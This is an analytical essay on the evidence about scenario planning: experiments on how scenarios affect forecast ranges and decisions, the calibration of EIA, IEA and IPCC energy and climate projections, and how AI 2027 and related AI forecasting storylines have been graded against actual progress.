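*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes exercises in which specialists on Canada and Japan worked through scenarios for several possible futures of those countries. The futures were mutually exclusive, but the probabilities the specialists gave them afterwards added up to more than one. The effect was larger among "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory and found it easier to dismiss stories that didn't fit. This is awkward for scenario planners because foxes were generally the better forecasters.

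### Whether a storyline hides other routes

In 2008, Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith used the first of these findings to argue against scenarios. Morgan repeats the argument in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, starting with evidence that people's ranges are too narrow. In 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, people gave ranges that should have missed the true answer only 2% of the time, but the ranges generally missed it more often.

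Morgan argues that adding detail to a storyline makes it seem more probable and makes other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to imagine. A planner who reads a vivid account of AI progress stalling because investors leave may stop asking what else could stall it. Scenarios usually come without probabilities, so nothing prompts the planner to check whether the routes they describe account for most of the chance of a stall.

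Morgan was also troubled by a handbook chapter in which Larry Gregory recommends using scenarios to raise people's expectation that something will happen. Gregory says this can help in "gaining acceptance of a forecast". Morgan thinks he is almost certainly right about the effect, and this worries him because scenarios could also make people accept a bad forecast.

Morgan applies the argument to sets of scenarios as well as single ones, but how strongly it applies depends on what the set varies. If each scenario has a different outcome and only one cause, readers can see that the outcome is uncertain but may overlook other routes to each outcome. The Centre for Future Generations' *Plateau* has this problem because it describes only one way to reach a plateau. Convergence Analysis' seven scenarios reach a shared outcome by different routes, which makes the other routes hard to overlook but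 may lead readers to overrate that outcome. The argument applies most strongly to a single storyline with late branches, which shows neither other outcomes nor other routes for the years before the branches.

Morgan's alternative is *bounding analysis*. Analysts choose one quantity, list everything that might make it very high and everything that might make it very low, and ask critics to find what they missed. Schweizer's range for American electricity demand in 2050 came from this method. It keeps the different causes without describing any of them in so much detail that people neglect the rest. The *Progress Stalls* scenario by Hobbs and colleagues has the same advantage because it lists possible causes, though it looks vague next to a full story.

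Analysts who only list causes can miss flaws in their thinking. Kokotajlo's team found problems in its ideas about a political slowdown only when it tried to write one in detail, and listing causes would not have exposed them. Analysts could get the benefits of both methods by listing causes first and then writing stories about a few of them.

### Whether scenarios widen people's ranges

Morgan's argument rests on general findings about judgement, so it needs direct tests. A scenario exercise could lead people to give wider ranges, give more accurate ranges or make better decisions, and achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others.

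The main evidence that scenarios widen people's ranges comes from *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993). MBA students chose strategic issues they knew about and forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share, giving a range for each. Their ranges were wider after they had used scenarios, but there was no control group, so some of the widening might have come from thinking about the same question twice.

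Schoemaker explains the benefit as using one bias to counteract another. A detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem believable, which offsets people's habit of making their ranges too narrow. Morgan describes almost the same mechanism but expects it to narrow people's ranges further. Both could be right, depending on whether the story's outcome is outside the range the reader already considers. A vivid account of superintelligence in 2027 may widen the range of someone who had never considered a date before 2050, but it will probably just make someone who already expects it in 2028 more certain.

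In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 participants one scenario, two scenarios or, in a control group, none. They then asked them to forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. People who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one, which is evidence against the idea that a second story reduces the overconfidence caused by the first.

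However, the number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain people were about the possible values. The experiment measured this uncertainty separately from confidence. Someone might widen a forecast of world population from 8–10 billion to 7–12 billion and still feel surer that 9 billion is the best single guess, because they now have reasons for it. An organisation that asks its staff only how confident they feel could therefore miss a change in their ranges.

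The two experiments differed in other ways. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the control group or the students' greater familiarity with Schoemaker's questions could explain the conflicting results.

The way planners present scenarios can widen the spread of forecasts. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people's forecasts for one scenario became more extreme, in that scenario's direction, when they had also read the opposite scenario. For example, people made higher forecasts from a best case, and were more confident in them, when they had also read a worst case. Showing both cases together may therefore widen the gap between the two forecasts even though neither scenario has changed.

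### Whether the forecasts become more accurate

In 1987, Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol asked people to forecast sales from past figures, and also gave some of them optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) report in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* that the scenarios made people more confident but not more accurate.

Goodwin and colleagues ran a similar test with 68 business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw 20 weeks of demand figures for six phones and tablets and forecast the next week's demand. A computer had generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the figures. The others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong terms.

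The students also gave the probability that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast. The researchers used this probability to work out how much variation each student expected, which the last two columns below show as a standard deviation.

| Group | Average forecast error, in units | Expected variation, steady products | Expected variation, erratic products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
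| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| **True variation** | | **12.5** | **25** |

The scenarios increased the average error by about 40%. They made no significant difference to the expected variation, which was far too low in every group. For the erratic products, the mild-scenario group's expected variation was 6.3, slightly better than the 5.4 in the group without scenarios. But even with a perfect central forecast, an 80% range would contain actual demand only about 25% of the time if it were based on 6.3, and 22% if it were based on 5.4.

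The students seem to have paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest figure. If demand had just risen, the best case looked right and they discounted the worst case, so they treated a random movement as the start of a trend. People forecasting AI could make the same mistake after an impressive or disappointing new model.

This experiment is not a fair test of long-range scenario planning, because it covered a single week and its scenarios contained no useful information. Demand came from a formula that didn't use them. The experiment shows that people struggle to disregard irrelevant stories, but it doesn't show that a well-researched account of why AI investment might stall would make their forecasts worse. Still, a reader of long-range scenarios rarely knows which ones are irrelevant, so the result is a reason for caution.

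### Changing minds and making decisions

Many scenario planners would reply that these experiments test the wrong thing. Arie de Geus, who worked on planning at Shell, described the purpose as "changing minds, not making plans", and Wack also judged scenarios by their effect on how managers saw their business. On this view, scenarios are useful if they help a manager notice a threat sooner or keep more options open, even if she can't give a better 80% range for the price of oil.

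Phadnis and colleagues tested whether scenarios achieve this aim by running workshops for American transport agencies with people who make such decisions. Executives, government planners and other experts judged investments such as roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert first studied one scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation, and then heard how groups with other scenarios had judged the investments.

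After considering all the scenarios, the experts at a port changed 69% of their judgements, either in their recommendation or in how sure they were of it. Their average confidence was 81% both before and after, though individual increases and decreases may have cancelled out. Confidence in a yes-or-no recommendation is also not the same as the width of a forecast range.

The effect of the first scenario should worry anyone who plans to show people only one. Among the judgements that changed, 63% of those about investments that suited the expert's scenario became more favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. For investments that looked wasteful in the scenario, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Yet the experts were asked whether the agency should make each investment, not whether it would be useful in their scenario, and the scenarios were assigned at random.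 Some of the shift may have come from the group discussion, because the same groups voted on which investments were useful.

Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for the experts as a whole. Scenarios may therefore have the least effect on people who are already certain, even though these people need them most.

At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. After the experts had worked with several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. This study had no control group either, and the questionnaire showed which options were flexible, so some experts may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

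*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) gives stronger evidence by comparing scenarios with a forecast. Participants used software that showed them one or the other, and recommended a strategy for managing a fishery. Those shown scenarios more often chose a strategy that worked reasonably well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones.

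Whether such choices are *better* depends on what happens and on the drawbacks of staying flexible. A road agency that holds back money may avoid building a useless motorway, or it may leave an existing one congested for another ten years. In the experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, where the researchers could calculate the best decision, students given scenarios planned production less well than the others because their forecasts were worse.

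Evidence from organisations is inconclusive. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviews 52 studies of scenarios and finds "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits people often claim. Several studies did report that participants learned something or thought more highly of their own strategic conversations. But few studies tested the claims in a laboratory, even fewer tested them in practice, and most case studies described a single success.

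Only one study in the review compared the performance of organisations that used scenarios and those that didn't. Among British computer consultancies, scenario users had higher profits and returns, but the results for water companies were mixed. As Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful firms may simply be more likely to do scenario planning. The review found no study that checked whether organisations that looked for robust strategies later performed better.

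Another study in the review asked managers and officials at a Californian water agency to compare scenario formats. They found traditional scenarios the easiest to understand and explain, but thought these gave too little of the information needed for planning. They rated scenario discovery, a computer search for conditions in which a plan fails, as the most useful format for choosing between plans but the hardest to explain. These opinions don't show that any format leads to better plans, but they suggest that the format most likely to persuade a minister may not be the most useful to her.

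Scenarios can also backfire. The European Environment Agency cites research suggesting that managers reject scenarios containing threats they can't do anything about. If an exercise shows that the current strategy will fail but offers no alternative, managers may put off the decision or defend the strategy more firmly. A story that ends in human extinction could have this effect on officials who see no way to prevent it, which is a practical reason to also include an ending in which someone's decision prevents it.

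These experiments support the claim that scenarios can change people's choices and may widen their ranges, but they do not show that the ranges become more accurate or that the choices turn out better. None of the experiments is more recent than 2019 and none used AI scenarios. In October 2026, *Polyscene* still described the evidence that scenario planning counters bias as mixed. Researchers could test AI scenarios fairly cheaply by giving some officials *AI 2027*, others a set of scenarios with different causes and the rest nothing, then asking all of them for ranges on questions whose answers will be known within a year or two.

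## How forecast ranges have compared with what happened

Nobody can check a long-range forecast until the years it covers have passed. Energy forecasters have several decades of results to check against. Climate researchers have about three decades, for projections that mostly run to 2100, and AI forecasters have only begun to collect results.

### How many forecasts a test needs

A forecaster is *calibrated* if coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges, matches the stated probability. One outcome is very weak evidence of calibration. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster who gives 80% ranges is equally likely to be calibrated or to be overconfident, with ranges that contain the outcome only half the time. The probability that the forecaster is calibrated rises from 50% to 62% if the next outcome falls inside the range, and drops to 29% if it falls outside. Twenty independent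 forecasts make the two much easier to tell apart. A calibrated forecaster has only a 3% chance of getting 12 or fewer outcomes inside the ranges, while the overconfident one has an 87% chance.

Long-range forecasts are rarely independent. A recession can push oil demand, electricity sales and carbon emissions below their forecast ranges in the same year, and an analyst who recorded three misses would be counting the same surprise three times.

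A method can also have respectable coverage over a decade and still fail in the years when a company most needs it. Wack cites Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who followed the best-known forecasters of the American economy from 1970. They did quite well for more than half of the period but made large errors on four occasions, all around recessions or turns in inflation. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts had the economy growing by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

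### Ranges around a base case

Wack's example from the oil industry is one company's 1978 range for world oil demand, which had proved badly wrong by 1984. He says the company put more resources into studying the future than most and was well respected for it, so carelessness probably wasn't the reason. But this is a single range from a single company, and Wack chose it to show how badly forecasts can fail, so it is very weak evidence about the method.

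Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, ran a much larger test using the *Annual Energy Outlook* of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Each edition has a reference case, which assumes that current laws and regulations continue, and several side cases, which change an assumption such as economic growth or the world oil price. Kaack and colleagues took the highest and lowest values from all the cases as the range for each year. They compared the ranges for 18 quantities, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales, in the editions from 2003 to 2014 with what had happened by 2015. They left out the 2009 edition because the EIA had updated its reference case but not its side cases.

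On average, only 13.7% of the actual values fell inside the range. A range of one standard deviation on either side of a well-calibrated normal forecast would contain about 68%.

The average covers about 1,100 comparisons, from forecasts made two to nine years ahead. The evidence is weaker than 1,100 independent comparisons would be, because they come from just 11 editions and count the prices of oil, gas and coal twice, once adjusted for inflation and once not. Even so, 13.7% is so low that the ranges were almost certainly too narrow to serve as a guide to what might happen.

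The EIA never promised that its range of cases would cover any particular share of outcomes. Kaack and colleagues explain that the side cases stay close to the reference case because each changes only one or a few assumptions. Wack saw the same weakness in sensitivity analysis. Yet the EIA wrote that its 2017 edition "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections" with side cases, which a reader could easily take as a claim about how much the range covers.

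The range's width also varied a lot between editions, and editions with more side cases tended to have wider ranges. A reader comparing two editions could conclude that the future of energy had become more uncertain when the EIA had only published more cases.

### Ranges built from past errors

Kaack and colleagues then tried a method that needs no scenarios. To put a range around a new five-year forecast, an analyst calculates the error in each forecast the EIA has previously made five years ahead. For prices, the error is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forecast to the actual value. The analyst then uses the standard deviation of these errors to draw a normal distribution around the new reference case.

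The forecasts in the second column of this table are invented, but the ranges use the standard deviations that Kaack and colleagues calculated from editions published between 1982 and 2016.

| Quantity | New forecast | 80% range, five years ahead | 80% range, ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price, per barrel | $50 | $24 to $105 | $15 to $172 |
| Natural gas price, per thousand cubic feet | $5 | $2.30 to $10.90 | $1.80 to $13.80 |
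| Electricity sales, billion kilowatt-hours | 4,000 | 3,790 to 4,240 | 3,630 to 4,460 |

The oil range is almost too wide to be useful, while the electricity range is narrow enough that it could help a power company plan. The width of each range reflects how accurately the EIA had forecast that quantity before.

To compare the methods, Kaack and colleagues needed a score that penalises ranges for being too wide as well as too narrow. They used the *continuous ranked probability score*:

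CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − I(x ≥ y))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or lower, y is the actual outcome, and I is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 10 units away from the central forecast, a single-number forecast scores 10. A normal distribution scores 8.9 with a standard deviation of 2, 6.0 with a standard deviation of 10, and 12.5 with a standard deviation of 50, so the widest forecast scores worse than the single number.

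The normal distribution based on past errors scored significantly better than the EIA's scenarios for all 18 quantities. The scenarios did only slightly better than the reference case alone. Kaack and colleagues also tried a more generous reading of the side cases, treating the distance to the farthest case as one standard deviation. Their best method for each quantity still scored better, and the difference was significant for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

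The paper does not report how often outcomes fell within the error-based ranges, so its test shows that these ranges were better than the scenarios but not that an 80% range would contain 80% of outcomes. Only about 30 years of forecasts were available, and the errors may change as models, markets and laws change. A normal distribution may also understate the chance of extreme errors.

Basing forecast ranges on past errors has a big advantage over listing drivers, because past errors include the effects of wrong equations, recessions, wars and inventions, whether or not anybody anticipated them. The method therefore captures some structural uncertainty without identifying its causes. But it doesn't show managers what to watch for, and Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing scenarios as well.

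Forecasters can't simply use past errors to correct the reference case. Shifting it by its typical past error made it less accurate for 16 of the 18 quantities. The EIA had often been wrong, but not consistently in the same direction.

AI forecasters can't yet use this method, because no team has decades of long-range forecasts with known outcomes. The AI Futures Project has published how far its median moved after each revision of its model, but those shifts only measure how much the forecasters changed their minds, and their eventual error might be larger or smaller.

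### A good total with bad parts

In a 2025 study, Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland compared the scenarios in the 1993 to 2022 editions of the *World Energy Outlook* with later events. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the *Outlook*, which many governments use for planning. Some of the scenarios extend current policies. Others start from a goal, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, and describe how the world could reach it.

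In a pv magazine column summarising the results, Lopez and two colleagues write that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that it greatly underestimated solar power. In the scenario with the most solar capacity, the 2022 net-zero scenario, yearly installations peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024, nearly reaching that peak 16 years early.

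In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) reads the same data as showing that nuclear power has produced less electricity than in any of the IEA's goal-based scenarios since 2010. He adds that editions from 2006 to 2008 projected a huge increase in electricity from coal, but the IEA had cut that projected increase substantially by 2010. The goal-based scenarios also showed total energy demand levelling off from about 2020, but it kept rising.

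The accurate projections of total demand would have been of little use to a solar manufacturer. A forecaster can get a total right while overestimating some of its parts and underestimating others, so good coverage of a total is weak evidence that the storyline behind it was right. Neither Pielke nor the column gives a coverage figure for the IEA's scenarios.

The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) says that the *World Energy Outlook* presents several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", so the IEA could fairly object to having them scored as forecasts. Nuclear power may have lagged behind the goal-based scenarios because governments didn't do what the goals required. Government inaction can't explain the gap for solar power, which grew faster than in scenarios that assumed governments would act.

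Lopez and his colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is the structure of the IEA's model. It seems to include only grid-scale batteries, leaving out home batteries and electric cars that can feed power back to the grid. The IEA's scenarios also make little use of surplus electricity to produce fuels. Both features would limit how much solar power the simulated energy system could absorb, and changing the other inputs would not remove that limit.

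The column's writers are not neutral, because they want the IEA to publish a scenario with fully renewable energy. In their group's research, solar capacity reaches 63.4 terawatts by 2050, about four times the IEA's highest figure. Solar power's recent growth supports their criticism of the IEA, but it doesn't yet show that their number is right.

### Emissions in the climate storylines

The IPCC's emissions scenarios are a better test of driver-based forecasting, because they combine different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. Fossil-fuel emissions have so far stayed within the range of the 40 scenarios published in 2000. This was easy to achieve, since the range was wide and most of the differences between the scenarios come later in the century.

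Checking the drivers is harder on the scenarios. Emissions are the product of two quantities:

Emissions = economic output × emissions per dollar of output

*Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections* compares the IPCC's 1992 and 2000 scenarios with what happened. Emission intensity rose in the early years of this century, although all the major scenarios projected a fall. Rapid growth in economies such as China's was a large part of the reason. Total emissions stayed within the scenarios' range, so the error would have misled only planners who relied on the range for intensity.

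The paper argues that researchers should compare growth rates as well as levels, because the scenarios start from different values. Suppose actual emissions start at 100 and grow by 2% a year, while a scenario starts at 110 and grows by 1%. After ten years both are at about 122, so the scenario looks accurate, but it is growing half as fast as actual emissions and will be too low from then on.

It also says that a formal statistical test of the scenarios was impossible because the emissions and output data came without uncertainty estimates. The IPCC gave the scenarios no probabilities, so nobody can say what share of outcomes should have fallen within their range.

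The top of the emissions range has attracted the opposite criticism. In RCP8.5, one of the IPCC's later set of pathways, emissions rise steeply through the century, largely from coal. Pielke argues that energy modellers knew such futures were implausible before the set was complete, and he calls the continued use of RCP8.5 a scandal. The IEA's cuts to its coal projections support his view of where coal use is heading. But coal consumption reached a record in 2024, according to the IEA, so its growth has slowed but it has not yet begun to fall.

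### How uncertain economic growth is

In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) estimated the uncertainty in one driver, the growth of income per person up to 2100. They used a survey of experts and, separately, a statistical method based on slow, long-lasting changes in past growth. Both approaches gave much more uncertainty than studies of climate change had assumed.

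Their main estimate is a median of 2.1% a year for the world from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly normal, the 80% range runs from 0.7% to 3.5%. This makes an enormous difference over 90 years:

| Growth per year | Income per person in 2100, compared with 2010 |
|---|---|
| 0.7% | 1.9 times |
| 2.1% | 6.5 times |
| 3.5% | 22 times |

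Climate researchers now mostly use five storylines called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which differ in population, education, technology and cooperation between countries. In these storylines, world income per person grows by roughly 1% to 3% a year. Under Christensen and colleagues' distribution, that range covers the most likely growth rates, but growth has about a 37% chance of falling outside it, with a 21% chance of being higher and a 16% chance of being lower.

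This 63% is an expected coverage that depends on the experts being right, so it can't be compared directly with the EIA's 13.7%. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, and if these experts did, the true coverage would be even lower. A statistical method based on historical data also found more uncertainty than the climate studies had assumed, which gives the experts' view some support.

Christensen and colleagues estimate a more than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed those in RCP8.5. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pielke, because their estimate is based on income growth and Pielke's argument is about coal. Income could grow faster than any storyline allows while coal declines faster than RCP8.5 allows. The scenarios' range would then be too narrow for income growth and too wide for coal. Widening only the growth range could make the highest emissions scenarios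 even less likely.

The same criticism has affected policy. From 2010, the US government used five scenarios to estimate the social cost of carbon dioxide, the damage done by one extra tonne. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports that critics faulted these scenarios for not covering the true uncertainty in output, population and emissions. The scenarios came from the Energy Modeling Forum, which had also run the 1980 oil exercise, and only one of the five included future climate policy. The paper replaces them with probabilistic projections in which population, output and emissions depend on one another. Those projections run for about 300 years, so it will be a long time before anyone can check them against outcomes.

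Using several drivers has therefore not reliably produced a wide enough range. The 12 oil scenarios that Draper combined gave a 90% range that still missed the 1986 price, and *Polyscene*'s search for possible wars didn't find the overlap between them. The IPCC scenarios covered many more combinations than the EIA's side cases do, but emission intensity fell in all of them. Adding combinations doesn't help when every one contains the same mistaken assumption. Morgan and Keith argue that detailed storylines hide other routes, which may explain why such assumptions persist.

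### Grading the AI storylines

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025 and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to "more like 75%" in a July update. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70% to 90%.

A pace of 65% means that in 12 months the world covered about as much ground as the story covers in eight. It doesn't mean that 65% of the predictions came true, or that the story has a 65% chance of being right. If the pace stays constant, a reader can use it to stretch the story's calendar. In April 2027, two years after publication, the story's leading company has just built an AI system that programs better than any person. The later dates would be:

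| Pace | When the world would reach the story's April 2027 |
|---|---|
| 65% | May 2028 |
| 70% | February 2028 |
| 75% | December 2027 |
| 90% | June 2027 |

The pace may well change. The story depends on AI systems speeding up AI research, and most of that speed-up happens after 2025. If it is weaker than in the story, the world will fall further behind the story, and a government that relied on the table would prepare too early. If it is stronger, the world could catch up.

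Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI were later than the story's, so a score below 100% is less of a failure than it looks. If we take the middle of each year, Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implied about 70% of the story's pace, and Lifland's median of 2031 implied about 36%. Progress so far is close to what Kokotajlo's median implied and much faster than what Lifland's did. Lifland could still be right, since his later date may reflect obstacles that have yet to appear.

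A single pace score leaves out much of what a storyline claims. If one measure advances at 130% of the predicted pace and another at 20%, they average 75%, the same as two measures that are both at 75%. Only the second pair would suggest that the storyline got their relative progress right. The score also doesn't measure causes. AI could advance at exactly the predicted pace because companies' higher-than-expected spending made up for a smaller contribution from automated research. The storyline would then be wrong about the causes, which would matter for what came next.

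The score also doesn't test the story's politics or its two endings, which are mostly still in the future. A pause in training, like the one OpenAI announced in September 2026, could slow progress for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the technology. The forecasters are also grading themselves. They have been open that progress is running behind the story, but independent graders might choose other measures or weight them differently.

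*What 2026 looks like* is harder to score because it gives few numbers. Some developments happened earlier than it predicted. It has AI systems matching expert players at Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta reported in 2022 that its Cicero system had finished in the top 10% of players with more than one game in an online league. Useful assistants arrive in 2026 in the story, but millions of people were using them well before that. The story also has the hype fading in 2024, when technology companies were spending more on AI than ever. A single score for pace would be misleading because the story underestimated both how quickly abilities would improve and how long enthusiasm would last.

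The story's broad prediction that huge numbers of people would talk to chatbots was impressive for 2021. But the story gave no ranges or probabilities, so its calibration can't be tested. Any count of its correct predictions would also depend on how the scorer divided the story into separate predictions, and on whether the one about hundreds of millions of people using chatbots counted for more than one about a board game.

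One of the ranges in the timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* can already be checked. Lifland put the doubling time of the time horizon between 2.5 and 9 months, and his team's April 2026 estimate of 4 to 4.5 months falls within that range. This was not a demanding test, because the range also includes all three doubling times METR published in January, which lead to very different forecasts. There is still no outcome to compare with the model's main output, the date of a superhuman coder.

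### What nobody has compared

The driver-based AI scenarios for 2030 can't be scored before then. The software plateau in Hobbs and colleagues' *Progress Stalls* is already out of date, but that counts against only one of the four scenarios. In 2030, researchers could check whether the actual level of each of the nine OECD indicators was between the lowest and highest levels in the scenarios. The nine results would probably be closely related, and Hobbs and colleagues never said how often the range should contain the outcome.

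No published study appears to have tested driver-based scenarios and single-storyline sampling on the same question and scored both against what happened. Comparing their separate records can't replace such a test, because the EIA was forecasting energy markets a few years ahead and the IPCC was describing emissions over a century. Any difference in how often their ranges contained the outcome could come from the subject or the length of the forecast rather than the method.

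Kaack and colleagues came closest to comparing the two approaches, since they scored two kinds of range on the same quantities in the same years. But one kind came from changing a few assumptions around a base case and the other from past forecast errors, with no causal story, so neither was a set of futures with different causes.

Researchers could run a fairer test with an old energy model, such as the EIA's model as it stood in 2005. They could produce one range by sampling the model's inputs around the reference case, and another by asking planners to write several storylines and change the model's assumptions to fit each one. Both the modelers and the planners would have to state probabilities, so that the researchers could compare coverage and CRPS for the years since. In 1992 the US National Research Council recommended running the EIA's model with Monte Carlo methods, but Kaack and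 colleagues describe this as difficult and perhaps not feasible, so the test might need a simpler model.

The planners would also know about shale gas, cheap solar panels and the 2008 financial crisis, and could hardly avoid including them in their storylines. A test on new questions would prevent this, but the researchers would have to wait years for the answers. They would also need many questions from different fields, because otherwise a single recession could determine which method did better.
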